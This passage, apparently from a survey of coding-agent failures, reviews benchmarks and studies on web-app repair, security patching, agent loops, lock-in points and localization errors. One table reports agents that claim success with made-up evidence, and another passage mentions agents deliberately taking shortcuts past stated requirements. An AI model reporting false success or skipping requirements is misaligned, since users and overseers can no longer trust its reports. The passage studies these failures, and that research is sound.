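More than half of the server errors (54.0%) concern the link to the database. Only the 9.7% in which the page could not fetch data are clearly failures between page and server. Including form errors would raise that share to 19.3%, and some unresponsive components probably belong there too, since a button can seem broken when the server doesn't respond.

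These shares describe the sample and not a typical agent, because a system with few errors contributed as many errors to it as one with hundreds. They also don't measure any of the three failures directly. A missing function may mean that the agent forgot a requirement or that it ran out of steps. The idea of an edit in the wrong place hardly applies to a new application, because the agent decides where the code goes.

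### Current scores and inherited code

Qwen3-Coder is well behind the best models of late 2026. Tran, Nashold and colleagues, in *Vibe Code Bench*, wrote specifications for 100 web applications and used a browser agent to check over 10,000 steps in the applications that models built from them. The best models then completed 58% of the tasks. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) gives much higher scores for December 3, all with the OpenHands harness:

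| Model | Score | Tokens per test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | 34.7 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 117.0 million |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | 18.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | 13.9 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 78.6% | 7.1 million |

The version number suggests that the benchmark has changed since the paper, so the rise from 58% is only a rough measure of progress. Token use is again a poor indicator of success. Sonnet 5.5 used 16 times as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra but scored only about two points higher.

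An agent that builds new applications well may still repair existing ones badly. To repair an application, it has to discover file names, layers and contracts that it would have chosen itself in a new one, but the existing code also gives it patterns to copy. *ViBench* tested nine models and found that adding features to a stable reference application was easier than building one from nothing. When the models extended their own earlier code, however, seven of the nine did worse. The quality of the existing code may therefore matter more than whether the agent starts from existing code at all. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a fully correct result on the first attempt only 46% of the time.

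Browser-level tests of changes to existing code go back at least to SWE-Lancer (2025), a set of freelance jobs. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) classifies these jobs as limited tasks with end-to-end tests. Web-Bench has 50 projects of 20 tasks each, and each task builds on the ones before it. Its tests use Playwright, a browser-automation tool, to operate the running application. An agent that fails a task twice forfeits the remaining tasks in that project.

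Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, ran several agents on Web-Bench. Within two attempts per task, the model GLM-5 completed 44.5% of the tasks, MiniMax M2.7 completed 26.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 21.5%. These are older models, with extended reasoning turned off and at most 30 iterations per task. The scores also look worse than the agents' success on individual tasks, because of the rule about forfeits. Suppose that an agent passes every task with the same probability *p*. The expected share of a 20-task project that it completes is

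$$S(p) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} p^{k}$$

The share is 39.5% for *p* = 0.9 and 19.8% for *p* = 0.8. A modest difference in skill, or some bad luck early in a project, can halve the score.

This makes Web-Bench a poor test of whether multiple layers make tasks harder for agents. In one set of runs, MiniMax M2.7 completed 38.0% of the tasks in the five full-stack projects and 24.2% in the six user-interface projects. In another set, it completed only 17.0% of the full-stack tasks. Yang and colleagues were testing a diagnostic system in the second set but had switched it off for full-stack projects, so the 21-point drop is most likely due to chance, amplified by forfeits. The first set is therefore weak evidence that full-stack work is easier.

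A failed page test also does not show which layer was at fault. The shop's page would show 120 dollars whether the service omitted or misnamed the discount or the page ignored a correct response. Yang and colleagues' system therefore runs two scripts after a failure, one that inspects the page in a browser and another that examines files, server logs and responses. Each script detects faults that the other misses, such as a misaligned layout for the first and a missing software package for the second.

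### Bugs in 200 existing applications

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how current agents handle web code they didn't write. It uses one real bug from each of 200 open-source web applications. The agent gets the code, a running copy of the application, a browser and a request that names only an area of the product, such as board sharing in the project tool Focalboard, so it has to find the bug as well as fix it. A second agent then follows written instructions in the browser to check that the bug is gone and that nearby features still work. This checker is reliable. It judged the bug fixed in 0.2% of the unrepaired applications and in 99.8% of those with the reference patch.

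Grok 4.6 did best, passing 59.0% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each passed 56.5%. Yao and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini model.

To find out where runs went wrong, they had GPT-5.6 Luna read each trajectory alongside a description of the correct fix. The averages cover 14 agents:

| Stage | Share of all runs | Share of runs that reached the previous stage |
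|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the affected feature | 75.4% | |
| Agent identifies the faulty behaviour | 50.0% | 66% |
| Agent identifies the cause | 43.8% | 88% |
| Repair passes the test for the bug | 41.0% | 94% |
| Nearby features still work | 40.8% | over 99% |

Agents failed most often before diagnosis, either because they never triggered the bug or because they saw it and took it for normal behaviour. In Focalboard, a shared board failed to appear in the recipient's sidebar. All four agents whose runs the paper describes reached that empty sidebar, but only two treated it as a bug. Claude Opus 5 decided the behaviour was intended because the existing unit tests checked for it.

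Only about one in eight runs that identified the faulty behaviour then missed its cause. Some of these runs blamed the wrong layer. In the search engine SearXNG, GLM 5.3 Flash noticed garbled ampersands in the search suggestions and blamed the browser's encoding of the query, but the server was escaping the text incorrectly. In the shop software EverShop, the same model made an incomplete repair that resembles the missing discount. It corrected the default stock value in the product editor but left out the API field that supplies the quantity.

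Yao and colleagues also gave five agents, none of them among the benchmark's top five, a description of each bug and the expected behaviour. Their pass rates rose from between 35.0% and 51.5% to between 96.0% and 96.5%. This is strong evidence that current agents can usually find the right code in an unfamiliar web application once they are told what is wrong.

There are two reasons to discount the 96% somewhat. The first is that the description for Focalboard requires that adding a member also put the board in that member's "default sidebar category", which nearly specifies the fix. A user would more likely report that a colleague can't see the board. If many descriptions are like this, the agents had less to diagnose than with an ordinary bug report. The second reason is that the browser check accepts any patch that produces the right behaviour on the screen. The coupon rule in the shop's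 page would pass a test of order 1042, so some successful repairs could be in the wrong layer.

Agents sometimes worked for a long time without results, but extreme cases were rare. On three of its 200 tasks, Qwen 3.8 Flash worked for nearly the full eight hours without producing a patch. Extra time generally did not help much. On 40 of the tasks, three agents improved when their time limit rose from 20 to 40 minutes, but not when it rose further.

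The agents also rarely opened a browser unless told to test in one. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened one on 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. They read code, ran commands and sent HTTP requests instead. GLM 5.3's success rate fell from 43.5% with the instruction to 31.5% without it, while Luna's fell only from 42.0% to 39.5%.

### Security repairs that follow the data

Repairing security holes is another useful test, because many depend on a value that passes through several parts of an application. In an SQL injection, for example, text from a web request becomes part of a database command. Wang and Meng built SlicePatch, which repairs such holes in PHP applications by showing a language model only the code involved (*Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*).

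SlicePatch needs a working example of the attack. It replays the attack, records which functions run and discards the rest. PHP code often chooses a file, class or function through a variable, so SlicePatch also records the actual choice and temporarily writes it into the code. A language model then picks out the line where the malicious input does its damage. From that line, *v*, an ordinary program works backwards to find every statement *s* that can lead to it:

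$$R(v) = \{s : s \to^{*}_{\text{control}} v\} \cup \{s : s \to^{*}_{\text{data}} v\}$$

The first set contains statements from which execution can reach *v*, and the second contains statements whose values can flow into *v*. The arrow with a star stands for a chain of any length. SlicePatch keeps the functions that contain these statements, along with related code from parent classes, and gives them to the model that writes the patch. In the medical-records application OpenEMR, this reduced 1.84 million lines to 1,486.

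The same method could help with the missing discount. Tracing `order` back from the page's total would lead to the object the service returns, which a text search for `discount` does not find. But the trace would have to cross an HTTP request between two programs, and SlicePatch follows only the PHP code on the server.

Wang and Meng tested the system on 96 vulnerabilities in 12 applications. They also varied how much code GPT-5 received:

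| Code given to GPT-5 | Repaired | Too long for the context window | Repaired, of those that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected functions (SlicePatch) | 91 of 96 (94.8%) | 0 | 95% |
| Vulnerable function only | 75 of 96 (78.1%) | 4 | 82% |
| All code that ran during the attack | 70 of 96 (72.9%) | 9 | 80% |
| Whole application | 26 of 96 (27.1%) | 50 | 57% |

When the prompt contained the whole application, 50 of the 70 failures came from exceeding the context limit. These failures are direct evidence of a full context window, which the IDE-Bench logs did not provide. The last column suggests that irrelevant code also hurts repair when it fits in the window, although the rows cover different vulnerabilities. Too little code is also a problem because the vulnerable function alone often lacks something the repair depends on. A coding agent would normally search and read selectively rather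 than load a whole application into its prompt, so the 68-point gain over the whole-application prompt doesn't show how much a coding agent would improve.

SlicePatch found the vulnerable code in 93 of 114 attempts. Of the 21 misses, 16 were in one application, the database tool phpMyAdmin.

**Missing test suites.** Seven of the 12 applications had no usable tests, and two had only limited ones. Wang and Meng describe even the existing suites as outdated and incomplete. Without usable tests, an agent can't begin with a failing test or use the suite to check its repair. SlicePatch instead sends varied requests to the original and patched applications and compares the responses. This matters because a patch can block the known attack and still be faulty. Across seven models, SlicePatch rejected about 7,000 candidate patches, 35.7% of which had blocked the original attack. Some still allowed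 a variant of it, while others contained syntax errors or broke normal functions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, both now old, produced nearly all of the patches that broke normal functions.

Telling agents where a vulnerability is saved tokens but did not increase the number of successful repairs in one study. *Agentic AI Framework for Web Vulnerability Detection, Mitigation and Patching* (Liu and Xie, 2026) used 230 repair tasks from PatchEval, a collection of real vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python code. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the paper's multi-stage system made 78 successful repairs both with and without the location, and a single agent made 73 either way. Knowing the location cut the single agent's average token use by 40%, from 1.62 million to 0.96 million. Much of its searching was apparently unnecessary, but that searching was not why repairs failed.

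By contrast, in older results that Liu and Xie cite, giving agents the location raised Claude Code's successes from 29 to 43 and SWE-agent's from 32 to 53, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Localization may thus have become less of an obstacle as models improved, though the comparison involves different agents as well as different models. The set of tasks an agent solves can also change even when the total stays the same.

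**Patches in the wrong location.** Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, studied 41 vulnerabilities in software that contains a language model, where the attack works through the model's output or decisions. They tested five repair systems with four models each. Of 571 failed repairs, 88 (15.4%) changed an irrelevant or incorrect location. The share ranged from 9.3% for AutoCodeRover to 20.3% for Aider. The percentages for all failure categories add up to more than 100%, presumably because a patch in the wrong place usually also fails a test.

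Many of these programs are libraries, not web applications, but one of the paper's examples is a web chat interface, ChuanhuChatGPT. The page displayed the model's output without cleaning out HTML that could be harmful. An agent added a cleaning step to the function that prepares messages, but the function returned before that step if a message already had a certain wrapper, so one attack still worked. The developers' fix cleans the output where it is displayed, so it covers every message. The agent's patch was in relevant code and stopped three variants of the attack, so it could easily not be labelled as an edit in an irrelevant or incorrect location.

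## Human readings of failed runs: how loops begin and why they continue

A failed test shows that a run went wrong, but someone has to read the log to find out when it went wrong and why the agent didn't correct it. *Failure as a Process* reports human annotations of 1,794 runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total. The tasks were command-line jobs, not repairs of layered web applications, but the logs show in detail how a wrong assumption can turn into a loop.

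### The runs and their annotators

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 240 jobs such as setting permissions on a shared folder or building a website in a Git repository. Each job comes with written instructions, a container to work in and tests of the container's final state. The study combined three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2) with seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 21 combinations solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks, so these agents were much weaker than current ones.

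The study excluded 1,197 of 5,040 possible runs because they ended abnormally or never finished. It then kept only the 89 tasks that had results for essentially every combination, which left 610 successful runs and 1,184 failed ones. Most of the abnormal endings came from infrastructure or harness problems, but the excluded runs also include timeouts. The study probably undercounts exploration loops, because runs in which an agent searched until time ran out would be missing from the data.

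Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run and cited evidence from the log. Two people then independently read every failed run, checked the evidence and decided the final labels. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 (0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means perfect agreement). But both started from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement.

### Three points in a failed run

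The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run:

| Point | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The mistake that determined the eventual failure, not necessarily the first mistake | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent never returned to a correct path | about 12 |
| First observable sign | The first output that shows something is wrong, such as an error message (if there is one) | about 16 |
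| End of the run | | 27 |

Half of the failed runs had gone wrong by step 7, long before most of them showed any sign of it. The medians in the table are five steps apart, but when the gap is measured within each run, the median time left to correct the decisive error before lock-in was only one step. In 39% of the failed runs, the error and lock-in came at the same step, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

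In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository and commit it, using the Terminus2 harness. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent treated the lack of output as success, but it was still in `/app`, outside the repository. The search probably found nothing, in which case `dirname` turns the empty result into a dot, which stands for the current directory, so the command "moves" the agent to the directory it is already in.

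At step 6, the agent tried to create a branch, again saw no output and began to build the site. The annotators placed the lock-in at this step. Git normally prints an error when it runs outside a repository, so the harness may have failed to capture a warning. From step 7 to step 22, the agent wrote every page in `/app`. At step 23, it tried to stage the files for the commit, and Git reported for the first time that the directory was not a repository.

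This run looked like good progress for 16 steps. The IDE-Bench rule for Infinite Exploration would not have flagged it, because the agent was writing files the whole time. The failure resembles a wrong modification point more than a search loop, since the pages may have been good but the agent wrote them where it could not commit them. Running `pwd`, which prints the current directory, would have exposed the mistake at step 3.

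The study defines "lock-in" by what the agent did, so the term does not imply that recovery was impossible. In this case, if the repository existed elsewhere in the container, the agent could probably still have copied the pages into it at step 23.

### What the agents got wrong

The annotators gave each decisive error one cause:

| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | False premise: acts on an assumption it has not checked | 30.7% |
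| | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreads output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Lacks knowledge of the subject, tool or API | 24.0% |
| | Chooses a reasonable strategy but carries it out badly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | External obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

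Misuse of information was the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%.

In a typical case of a false premise, an agent using Gemini got the message `sudo: not found` and concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder `/srv/shared`. The message means that `sudo`, a program for running commands as the administrator, is not installed. The agent eventually built the folder in its own home directory instead. That directory was `/root`, which belongs to the administrator, so the agent almost certainly had full permissions from the start.

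The "available" information behind the 57.9% includes facts that the agent could have looked up but never did, as in both examples above, so the figure doesn't measure context loss. The closest category to context loss is the 14.9% of runs, about 176, in which the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement. But this category combines agents that no longer used the requirement with agents that deliberately took a shortcut, and a reader often can't tell which happened from the log alone.

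### Why the loops continue

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In the others, the agent kept working, and the annotators classified what it mostly did:

| Behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
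| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

The first two rows are loops in the ordinary sense. They occurred in 39% of the failed runs but took up 68% of the steps after lock-in, which the study counts as wasted. In the kind that wastes more steps, the agent detects that something is wrong and tries one plausible repair after another, but all of them address the wrong cause.

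The same could happen with the shop's missing discount. Suppose an agent assumes the checkout code never saved the discount. It rewrites that code, reloads the page and still sees 120 dollars. It then changes the data type, reloads the page and sees 120 dollars again. Every round contains an edit and a test, so the log looks like normal debugging. But no change to the checkout code can fix the page, because the database already holds the discount. The agent needs to check its diagnosis, which it could do with one database query.

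In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But before lock-in, the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

The study concludes that recovery depends on acting on errors more than on seeing them. This is plausible, but some of the gap between 92% and 37% comes from the definitions. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent can respond at any point. In a failed run, the agent has to respond before lock-in, which often comes one step after the decisive error and before any signal. The agent that built the website got its first clear signal 17 steps after lock-in, so it could not have responded in time.

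The study also tested whether another model could notice a failing run early, which matters for any product that tries to stop loops automatically. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the openings of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and judged whether each run had already passed lock-in. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when it knew just the name of the task. When it also knew the task's core requirements, it caught 28.8%. The improvement was largest, from 3% to 22%, where the agent had neglected a requirement. The model warned before lock-in in only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures. Many of these runs looked healthy from their actions alone, and a monitor had to know the goal to see the problem.

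Training may affect how long an agent keeps trying. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on shorter and longer example runs. Longer examples helped on tasks that required recovery from errors but made the agent worse on some simple tasks. On a task with the text editor Vim, the agent with the 8K training horizon succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13.0 turns on average, while the agent with the 16K horizon succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23.1 turns. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success. Persistence may also have done harm on another simple task. In the logs, the agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then either corrected it repeatedly or broke the script.

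### Models that loop in one harness but not in another

Whether an agent gets stuck in a loop can also depend on how well the model works with its tools. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran three fairly small open-weight models in six harnesses on the same 100 repair tasks from Python repositories. Of the 1,800 runs, 1,100 failed. The largest category of failure was a no-progress loop or an exhausted budget (386 runs, 35.1% of failures), followed by wrong or incomplete fixes (362 runs).

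Qwen3-Coder-Next solved the most tasks overall but also looped most, with 57% of its failures in this category. The figure was 30% for GLM-4.7-Flash and 21% for Devstral-Small. These averages hide large differences between harnesses. The counts below follow from the shares and success rates that Zhao and colleagues report:

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next: loops or exhausted budgets | Devstral-Small: loops or exhausted budgets |
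|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 74 of 78 failures (95%) | 17 of 69 failures (25%) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 33 of 43 (77%) | 39 of 78 (50%) |
| AutoCodeRover | 52 of 81 (64%) | 8 of 73 (11%) |
| OpenHands | 12 of 37 (32%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |

Moving from SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent cut the number of such failures by more than half for Qwen3-Coder-Next but more than doubled it for Devstral-Small. The tendency to loop therefore depends on the combination of harness and model. The number of tasks solved with SWE-agent also varied by model. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 51 with it, as many as with any other harness, while Qwen3-Coder-Next solved only 22.

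The structure of the harness limits looping. Agentless takes the model through a fixed series of stages and doesn't let it choose its own commands. A typical run has only four model calls, which leaves little room for a loop, and only 2 of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 61 failures with Agentless fell into this category. Agentless still solved fewer tasks than OpenHands with all three models.

These labels are less certain than those in *Failure as a Process*, because language models assigned them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 784 of the 1,100 failures (a kappa of 0.60), and Sonnet 5 settled the rest. The loop label also covers both agents that repeat themselves and agents that make slow progress until they reach a limit, and the limits differed between harnesses. The reviewers had to choose the first label that matched, and the loop label came before the one for editing the wrong file,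 so an agent that looped in the wrong file would count only as a loop.

### Do long runs cause failure?

Loops make runs longer, so a long run may be a warning sign. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that two agents' failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than their successful ones, and suggested that stopping runs early could save computation.

In the 9,374 runs that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but among agents on the same task the successful runs were usually longer. This is a reason to be cautious about treating a long run as a sign of failure.

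Both results can be true even if length has no effect on success. Suppose that a careful agent and a hasty agent each try 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The number of steps depends only on the agent and the kind of task:

| | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90 solved, always 30 steps | 60 solved, always 20 steps |
| Hard tasks | 50 solved, always 60 steps | 10 solved, always 50 steps |
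| Average length of successful runs | 40.7 steps | 24.3 steps |
| Average length of failed runs | 55.0 steps | 40.8 steps |

For each agent, the failed runs are longer, because most of its failures are on hard tasks. Now compare the two agents on the easy tasks alone:

$$\text{successful: } \frac{90 \times 30 + 60 \times 20}{150} = 26 \qquad \text{failed: } \frac{10 \times 30 + 40 \times 20}{50} = 22$$

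The successful runs are longer here because more of them come from the careful agent. The same happens on the hard tasks, where successful runs average 58.3 steps and failed runs average 53.6. But no run in this example succeeded or failed because of its length.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's data fit the first half of this explanation well, since all 19 agents took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved. The reversal does not prove that longer runs help, because agents that take more steps may use better models, and the dataset has only one run per agent and task.

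**Search loops in successful runs.** A long stretch of searching is a more specific measure than length. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) counted a search loop whenever an agent made at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. They studied 2,500 runs of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 on the same kind of Python repairs. Unlike the IDE-Bench figures, theirs also cover successful runs. Search loops occurred in 56.1% of the failed runs and 41.1% of the successful ones.

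Difficulty accounts for some of that 15-point gap. Search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks, 49.5% on medium tasks and 67.6% on hard ones, and the failed runs included more hard tasks. If the rate depended only on these three levels of difficulty, the gap would be about 6 points. The other 9 points could reflect harm from the loops, differences between agents, or differences in difficulty within each level.

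Most runs in the sample succeeded, so the same figures imply that about two thirds of the runs with a search loop solved their task. Stopping every agent after ten reads in a row would interrupt more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed. That threshold may also be too low for a layered application, where an agent following one request can read a page, a route, a service and a schema before it has a reason to edit anything.

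Agents can also take more actions without getting stuck. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* compares runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at different effort settings. From the lowest setting to the highest one tested, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4, while the number after the last successful edit or passing test fell by half an action. More than half of the additional actions were searches and file reads. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after the last edit also rose, from 12.7% to 66.8%.

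The actions an agent repeats are more informative than the number of steps it takes. *DeployBench* (2026) tested agents on installing and running research software. In failed runs, the agents spent less time inspecting the environment and more time retrying installations and builds. The number of steps also depends on what counts as a step. Grok 4.20 issued 10.4 shell commands per task, but these contained 115.3 smaller commands chained together.

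### Testing a cause by replaying the run

Annotators who know that a run failed will look for a mistake that explains it and usually find one, but that mistake need not have caused the failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that identifying the "decisive step" is a judgement, and that correcting a different step might also have saved the run.

A replay can test such a judgement. Canale and Soulis restore the agent's environment to its state before the suspected mistake, replace that one action and let the same agent continue. They do this five times. Because an agent may succeed on a second try anyway, they also replay its original action five times and subtract the success rate:

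$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes with the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}$$

If the agent succeeds in four out of five runs with the new action and one out of five with the old one, the correction raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. The tasks are office jobs such as processing refunds, but rerunning the old action as a control would also be useful for coding. *MASIF* (2026), a study of systems with several cooperating agents, shows why such a control matters. On one set of mathematics problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed without any correction, and adding a correction brought no clear further benefit.

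*Failure as a Process* includes no replays, so its 30.7% for false premises is an informed reading of the logs, not a measured effect. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, provide some evidence that false beliefs cause bad patches. They examined the written reasoning of four open-weight models in 400 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, of which 188 failed. For each failed run, a researcher corrected the patch and then looked in the agent's reasoning for false claims behind the patch's defects. At least one such claim appeared in 127 of the 188 runs.

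Wang and colleagues then replayed each run until just before submission and sent the agent a message that corrected one false claim. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases (89.0%), usually with a small edit. Only 21 of these corrections (11.5%) solved the whole task, partly because other defects remained. Correcting all the relevant claims at once solved 22 of the 188 failed tasks.

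The 89.0% is strong evidence that the agents could have avoided these defects if they had known the facts, but weaker evidence that the false claim was the original cause, because the agent also learned from the message where its patch was wrong. There was no control in which the agent received only a general request to check its work.

In the same study, false beliefs also appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, where the agent corrected them later or its patch did not depend on them. Even in the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 was directly linked to a defect. A reader who stops at the first false belief in a failed run could easily mistake a harmless one for the cause of the failure.

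Some of these cases come from web applications. In the forum software NodeBB, an agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It considered whether the check should be case-sensitive and decided "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts tags to lower case before storing them, so an ordinary user could enter `LOCKED`, pass the check and create the reserved tag `locked`. In the music server Navidrome, an agent assumed that an existing permission check covered every change to a playlist. The check covered only changes to the tracks, so other users could still overwrite the details of a public playlist.

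In both cases, the agent made a false assumption about what another part of the application did. Layers might encourage this kind of mistake, but Wang and colleagues do not compare web applications with the other software in their sample, so these cases do not show that such mistakes are more common in web applications.

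## Comparisons of where agents look and edit with the correct patch

In NodeBB and Navidrome, agents made false assumptions about code outside the part they were editing. Researchers can measure how often agents miss such code by comparing what the agents read or edited with the reference patch. One study attributes 7% of failures to localization and another attributes 82%, largely because the studies count different things.

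### Scoring by file, function and line

Suppose the task is to let the shop's customers leave a delivery note at checkout. The checkout page must send the note, the route function must accept it, the service must add it to the order, and the Mongoose schema must define a field for it. The reference patch therefore changes four files. To write it, an agent needs to see five blocks of code (functions or similar units) in those files, 60 lines in all.

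One agent opens the page, the route, the service, the currency formatter and an email template. It reads eight blocks with 300 lines and never opens the schema. Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent found, and precision is the share of the code it read that was needed:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{needed and read}}{\text{needed}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{needed and read}}{\text{read}}$$

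| Level | Needed | Read | Needed and read | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 4 | 5 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| Blocks | 5 | 8 | 3 | 60% | 38% |
| Lines | 60 | 300 | 30 | 50% | 10% |

Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 67% for files and only 17% for lines. Low precision isn't necessarily a fault, since reading code to rule it out also lowers an agent's precision.

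The same formulas work for edits, but some studies use an all-or-nothing rule instead. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* counts a file match only if the agent's patch changes every file that the reference patch changes, and it ignores extra edits. An agent fails this test if it adds the delivery note to the page, the route and the service but does not change the schema, or if it edits only the currency formatter.

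The study applied the same rule to functions and to hunks, the separate groups of lines that a patch changes. Its main source of tasks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 Python repositories that professional developers have checked. The table pools the results there for three agents, with 789 successful runs and 550 failed ones:

| The agent's patch leaves out at least one reference | Successful runs | Failed runs |
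|---|---|---|
| File | 6.5% | 37.1% |
| Function | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Hunk, even with a tolerance of five lines | 82.4% | 95.3% |

Failed runs left out a file almost six times as often as successful ones, which makes a missing file a useful warning sign. Most successful patches also left out a function, so that omission is a poor sign of failure. A bug often has several correct fixes within one file, for example in a function that calls the one the developers changed. A study that treats every mismatch in functions or lines as a localization error will therefore find many such errors, including in patches that work.

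### Wrong place, missed place and wrong logic

An agent can fail at the delivery note in at least three ways. It can edit only the email template, which is the wrong place. It can change the page, route and service correctly but miss the schema, so Mongoose drops the note without an error, as it did with Sandra's extra field. Or it can change all four files but get the logic wrong, such as by cutting off every note after 20 characters. Comparing edit locations with the correct patch can reveal the first two failures, but the third patch gets a perfect score for its files despite the faulty logic.

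*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of edits in the wrong place, taken from the logs of 150 tasks that at least one of three tools had failed. In one example, a bug report about the web framework Django showed that a form field, `MultiValueField`, did not enforce its required subfields. The agent changed the validation code in that class. The developers' fix concerned the attributes of the HTML input and was in another file, `boundfield.py`, which the agent never looked at because the report mentioned only the field.

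In another case, the mathematics library SymPy crashed in `radsimp.py`, and the agent handled the error in that file. The cause was in `sqrtdenest.py`, which had passed an empty list to the function that crashed. Both agents edited the code named in the report or error message. Similarly, a user who reports a wrong price on an order page would point an agent to that page.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task in which agents missed one of the places they needed to edit. They had to add a parameter, `violation_error_code`, to all of Django's classes for database constraints. They changed the base class and the related classes in the same module, but overlooked `ExclusionConstraint`, which is in a separate directory for PostgreSQL. Their patches worked with the default database settings but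 failed with PostgreSQL.

**Wrong logic.** Liu and colleagues describe a task in which a password reset link should stop working once the user's email address changes. The agent edited the right function and added the address to the data that the link depends on. However, it assumed that every application stores the address in a field called `email`, while Django lets developers choose another name and has a method that returns that name.

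Some failed patches have none of these problems. Jiang and colleagues judged that 40 of the 243 failures they studied (16.5%) were reasonable solutions that failed the tests because of details the task had not specified. In one, the agent stored a length limit as text instead of as an integer, which produced identical HTML but failed a test that checked the type.

### Why the estimates range from 7% to 82%

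Jiang and colleagues report the lowest figure. They gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, three times each, in the simple harness mini-SWE-agent. Of the 900 runs, 243 failed. Three of the researchers examined the failed runs and labeled each with the earliest mistake that determined the outcome. They attributed 90 failures to strategy or logic, 71 to a misunderstanding of the problem, 61 to the validation stage, 17 to localization and 4 to tools. The abstract calls localization the stage with the lowest failure rate, although the paper reports fewer tool failures.

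Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, report a similar share, 8.7%, for runs they collected to train other models. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *BLAGENT*, report a much higher share. They built a system that finds the files relevant to a bug report, connected it to Agentless, the harness with fixed stages described earlier, and traced about 82% of the unresolved tasks to localization.

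| Study | Models and harness | What counts as a localization error | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent | The agent neither read nor changed a needed place, and this was the main early mistake | 7% | 2% |
| Liang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, at most 40 steps | The edit looks relevant, but the final check misses part of the target tests | 8.7% | about 2% |
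| *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* | OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus with models from 2024 and 2025 | The patch leaves out at least one reference file | 37% | 15% |
| Liu and colleagues | Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A reader of the log finds that the tool misjudged where to edit, perhaps among other errors | 51% | not reported |
| Al Mamun and Uddin | Agentless with GPT-OSS-120B | The right file or function is not among three candidates, or the edit is too far from the reference patch | 82% | 48% |

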